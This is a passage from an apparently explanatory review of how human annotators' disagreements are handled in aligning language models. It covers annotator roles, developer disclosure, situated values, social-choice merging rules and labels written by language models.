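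| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | "Would your community call this harmful?" | No | Keep the 60–40 split |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the model be allowed to give this advice?" | No | A rule that the losing side has reason to accept |

Majority vote can suit three of the four rows, but for different reasons. For extension, it removes random departures from the designers' view. For facts, the usual argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem. If eleven annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time, and adding annotators makes the label more likely to be wrong. Coyne adds that people exposed to a harm may notice it when others don't, so a varied group can find harms better than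 a proportional one.

When the labels need authority, a majority vote can settle a dispute without anyone having to claim that the winners are correct. Coyne notes that majority voting is easier to defend when the same people vote on many issues, since those who lose one vote may win another. A group that loses every time has less reason to accept the results.

### Projects that mix the roles

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is Coyne's clearest example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out most annotator candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement. Coyne classifies this as evidence, although the researchers also discussed hard cases with annotators on Slack,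 which would have brought in some of the researchers' views.

He argues that extension and authority can't be combined. A developer who selects annotators for agreeing with the company can't also claim that they represent the public. Such a claim could mislead people about who is responsible for the model's behaviour, because the annotators would appear to have made decisions that the company controlled.

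Vague instructions also lead annotators to take on different roles. If a developer asks only whether a response is "harmless", one annotator may apply company policy, another her own standard and a third his guess about what most people think. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement is often low. He doesn't test the idea, but it fits the experiment by Röttger and colleagues in which people given only a short definition of hate speech barely agreed.

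### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't tell which role annotators played without knowing who they were and what instructions they received. Xu and colleagues report that major developers almost entirely stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. They cite *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which searched the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions about alignment.

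| Project | What the documents disclose about annotators |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 40 contractors, 53% in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States; 75% under 35; 90% with a degree |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | All in the United States; 68% White; about 80% aged 45 or under; over 70% with a degree |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Screening tests, which may not have applied to preference annotators; no numbers or demographics |
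| GPT-4 and later | Nothing further |
| Claude 3 and 4 | Outside platforms manage the workers; no demographics |
| Gemini | Some projects consider diversity; no details |
| Gemma and Qwen | Nothing |

The table supports the claim for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google and Alibaba had disclosed little to begin with. Chalkidis could examine only what companies publish, so his survey doesn't show whether they choose annotators less carefully than before. He suggests that the companies may be protecting trade secrets, concentrating on reasoning and other new abilities, or relying more on feedback from language models.

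Demographics alone wouldn't be enough to interpret a label, because its meaning can also depend on the annotator's instructions. According to Chalkidis, the InstructGPT researchers told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Few of the later documents explain what annotators should do when these aims conflict.

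### Variation as an end in itself

Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because they see it as an embodiment of human pluralism. They would keep it even when it doesn't improve the model, whereas a developer who values disagreement only as a training signal could then discard it.

Their main reason is the influence of language models. People ask them for facts and advice, and the models can affect political beliefs, so effects too small to notice in one conversation could matter across a society. This is a good reason to worry about models that flatten people's views. But the argument is about consequences, and doesn't show that variation has value apart from them. Someone who believed that more uniform answers would reduce polarisation could use the same reasoning to argue for less variation.

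Xu and colleagues don't want to preserve mistakes, and they acknowledge that mistakes are hard to separate from real differences. They cite Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences for the claim that annotation errors explain fewer than a quarter of disagreements, but that study didn't count annotators' mistakes.

Their practical proposals, which come largely from survey research, are that developers define the population they want to represent, recruit annotators by quotas, and correct any remaining imbalance with weights. Suppose people over 50 make up 20% of the annotators but 40% of the population, and 70% of them call a reply harmful, compared with 40% of younger annotators. The unweighted share who call it harmful is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. Weighted to match the population, the share is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%, a majority. The correction works only if the older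 annotators judge replies as other people their age would, and those who do online annotation work may not.

### One word, several values

Even annotators who form a representative sample may be answering different questions. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), argue that values are "situated", meaning that people give them concrete content in particular circumstances. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how a person's social position affects what they know.

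Fairness is one of their examples. In a tradition going back to Aristotle, it means treating like cases alike, so the friend should face the same consequences as any colleague who pads his expenses. In the philosopher John Rawls's theory, it means making the worst-off people as well off as possible, which might support leniency if the friend is badly paid and would lose his job. Two annotators could agree that fairness matters most and still attach the label to opposite replies.

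The actions that serve a value also change with the setting. Arzberger and colleagues suggest that a bank that wants to protect the worst-off should avoid loans that people can't repay, while a hospital with the same aim should avoid missed diagnoses. Since approving a bad loan is a mistaken yes and missing an illness is a mistaken no, a reward model that learned caution from one setting could favour the more harmful mistake in the other. People also rank values differently, for instance when they weigh free speech against protection from hate speech.

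In a hypothetical case, an annotator under acute stress prefers a comforting answer to a practical one. The dataset records her choice but not her state of mind, and the trained model becomes more comforting to everyone who mentions stress, including people who wanted practical help. Arzberger and colleagues therefore propose collecting annotators' reasons and circumstances, and asking users about their values while they use the system.

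No record could be complete, since they say themselves that a situation involves a nearly infinite number of factors, from religion to mood. They reply that situations and people have much in common, so developers needn't treat every case individually. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide which differences matter enough to record, and a detailed record of religion and mood would be intrusive. Their suggestion that situated values could rest on a shared moral basis has a similar problem, because many annotators would reject their example, act utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total happiness they produce.

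### When should a minority lose?

Some disagreement should not affect what the policy does. If three annotators in ten think that a dangerous dose of medicine is safe, a policy that reproduced their view 30% of the time would injure people. Other annotators understand the question but approve of harm. Someone may sincerely believe that an unfaithful partner deserves a beating, but the policy shouldn't recommend beatings in proportion to how many people hold that view.

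Safety rules also have to work every time. Suppose 70% of annotators think a model should refuse to explain how to make a poison, and developers train it to refuse in 70% of runs. Its refusals would match the annotators' split but give little protection, because a user who asks four times would have a 76% chance of getting at least one answer.

Another reason for companies to keep control is that they answer for what their models do. Coyne says they have a legitimate interest in how a model speaks on their behalf, and warns that if annotators decide, it may become unclear who is responsible for harm. These points favour extension, but he also sees the drawback that a few designers make decisions for everyone else.

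One reply is that developers can record a judgement without training the policy to repeat it. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions. The labels from annotators who misjudged the dose would stay in the dataset, where researchers could study them, but the policy would get no reward for agreeing with them. But if the policy always follows the majority, a recorded dissent is little help to a person who wants advice that fits his own values.

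Coyne's own reply is to separate the questions and give each one its own annotators, instructions and merging rule.

| Question | His example | Annotators' role |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Is this medicine dosage correct? | Evidence about facts |
| Offensiveness | May the model repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about community opinion |
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension |
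| Political controversy | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Authority |

This works well for the dosage question, where the labels have no need to represent wrong answers. The poison request would have to be split further. Experts could judge how dangerous the instructions are, and the developer or a representative group could decide how much danger justifies a refusal. That decision would stay the same for every run.

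The election question has a factual answer, but Coyne assigns it to a representative group because a refusal affects democratic legitimacy. That group could vote for the model to withhold a known fact. If the question were classified as factual, the model would give the answer. Whoever sorts the questions therefore has much of the power that the separate roles were meant to distribute.

Developers also have to combine the results when aims such as honesty and style conflict. Coyne points out that every training method weights these aims somehow. Developers can ask which of the three roles should determine the weights, he notes, but someone must then choose that role too.

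### No merging rule meets every condition

Even with the right people and the right question, developers must still decide how to combine the answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recommends using social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into group decisions.

Their example with 23 voters also works for three answers to the expenses question. Response A recommends a private talk, B recommends telling the manager, and C recommends a talk now and a report later if the friend doesn't repay the money.

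| Number of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B 12 to 11.

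A third rule, ranked pairs, is based on the majority for each pair of responses. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The rule discards the narrowest win, A's over B, which makes B the winner, so each of the three rules picks a different response.

Better rules can't remove this problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow set out conditions for merging rankings of three or more options. A rule should work for any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent group ranking, and put A above B if everybody does. It should also rank A against B using only people's preferences between those two. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator. Developers who don't want a dictator usually have to relax the last condition, and then the other responses in a dataset can affect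 which of two responses ranks higher.

Conitzer and colleagues discuss another condition, independence of clones, that is especially relevant to chatbots. Under this condition, adding a near-copy of one response should not change whether a different response wins. Suppose 52% of annotators prefer A, 48% prefer B, and the response with the most first-place votes wins. If a developer adds a reworded A and A's supporters split equally between the two versions, each version gets 26% and B wins with 48%.

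Borda count fails in the opposite direction, because adding a copy of a response can help that response win. If 60% prefer A to B, A wins. Now add a slightly worse copy of B, so that 60% rank A first, then B, then the copy, while 40% rank B first, then the copy, then A. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points and B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so B wins. Standard reward models can rank responses by Borda count, and language models often produce several versions of the same answer. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Procaccia and colleagues that a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can satisfy a version of the condition that copies should not change the winner.

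Some reward models rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains how this happens when a model's score is a weighted sum of features, such as scores for care and loyalty. If two responses have almost the same features, their order barely affects the total loss, so the weights that best fit the other comparisons can put them in the wrong order. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a Bradley–Terry model that can give every response any score does respect unanimous preferences, but may still rank a pair against the majority.

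The annotators' role partly determines which conditions matter. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if two people swap ballots, so nobody's vote counts for more. This condition suits a representative group with authority, but a doctor's judgement of a medicine dose should probably outweigh a layperson's. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might give experienced annotators more weight.

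The rule for merging ratings also affects whether annotators answer honestly. Suppose an annotator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the developer uses the mean, the annotator can lower the result from 5 to 4 by giving 0 instead of 3. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't help her.

Such a system could also use principles as the voters instead of people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that annotators could justify each ranking by principles from a fixed list. Developers would train a model to rate responses by each principle and to combine the ratings. For the reply about the expenses, the ratings for loyalty and honesty would in effect be votes. The choice of principles would then influence the outcome, because a list that included care, kindness and compassion would count much the same concern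 three times.

### Asking the public

A few developers have asked larger groups of people how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, many about subjects on which people's values differ, and explained their rankings. The researchers compared these rankings with those of a language model told to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

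People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec. The average could also hide a minority who disagreed much more often. If 80% of participants agreed with the rankings 87.5% of the time and the others only 50% of the time, the average would still be 80%.

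In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence but had no authority. Researchers and a reasoning model turned their answers into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that a participant could hardly judge from single prompts, such as large-scale political manipulation. This is a fair reason not to follow the rankings automatically. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether it had understood their views.

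The exercise also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. All participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI published the data, so outside researchers can study the disagreements. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which OpenAI is investing.

Anthropic researchers earlier took part in an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults helped write the principles for a model. Chalkidis reports that the resulting model was less biased on many social dimensions and more responsive to contentious prompts than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. He found no sign in the 2025 documents that the main developers had made public participation part of their normal process. OpenAI's exercise is a partial exception, because it was meant to change the Spec that the company's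 models follow.

### Labels written by language models

Public exercises produce much less feedback than training needs, and developers increasingly get training feedback from language models. A model can label a text a thousand times, but the disagreement among its labels may not match the disagreement among people.

Models seem to have trouble with many of the same texts as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from each of 13 models with those of a human coder on texts from earlier studies. In the studies where human coders were more reliable, it found average agreement of about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided the other coders. The models also disagreed more with one another on those divided texts, so a developer could use disagreement between models to decide which texts to send to more people.

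Identifying which texts divide annotators is easier than predicting how much they will disagree. If a share p of annotators answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question, the variance of their answers is p × (1 − p). Suppose annotators split 60–40 on one text and 90–10 on another, while a model predicts 90–10 and 99–1. The model correctly ranks the first text as more divisive, but it predicts variances of 0.09 and about 0.01 when the actual variances are 0.24 and 0.09.

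| Text | Variance among people | Variance predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The model correctly identifies the first text as more divisive but greatly underestimates the disagreement about both. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore measures the two abilities separately. It also points out that developers optimise language models to predict the majority label, which does little to teach them the size of the minority.

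*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review, reports that language models' judgements show less disagreement than people's do, and that having models reason before answering has had mixed results in correcting this. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), also a review, cites work which found that the spread of models' labels partly matches the spread of people's, to a degree that varies by model. Using several models may therefore add variety without adding the missing human views.

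How serious this is depends on what the labels are meant to represent. When a model applies the company's written policy, it extends the designers' judgement to new cases, and the designers can check its labels against their own. If the labels are meant as evidence of public opinion, understating how much people disagree is a serious error, and developers can detect it only by asking people. A language model is not a member of the public, so its labels can't carry the authority of a representative group, but it could apply principles that such a group had chosen, as in the experiment with American adults.
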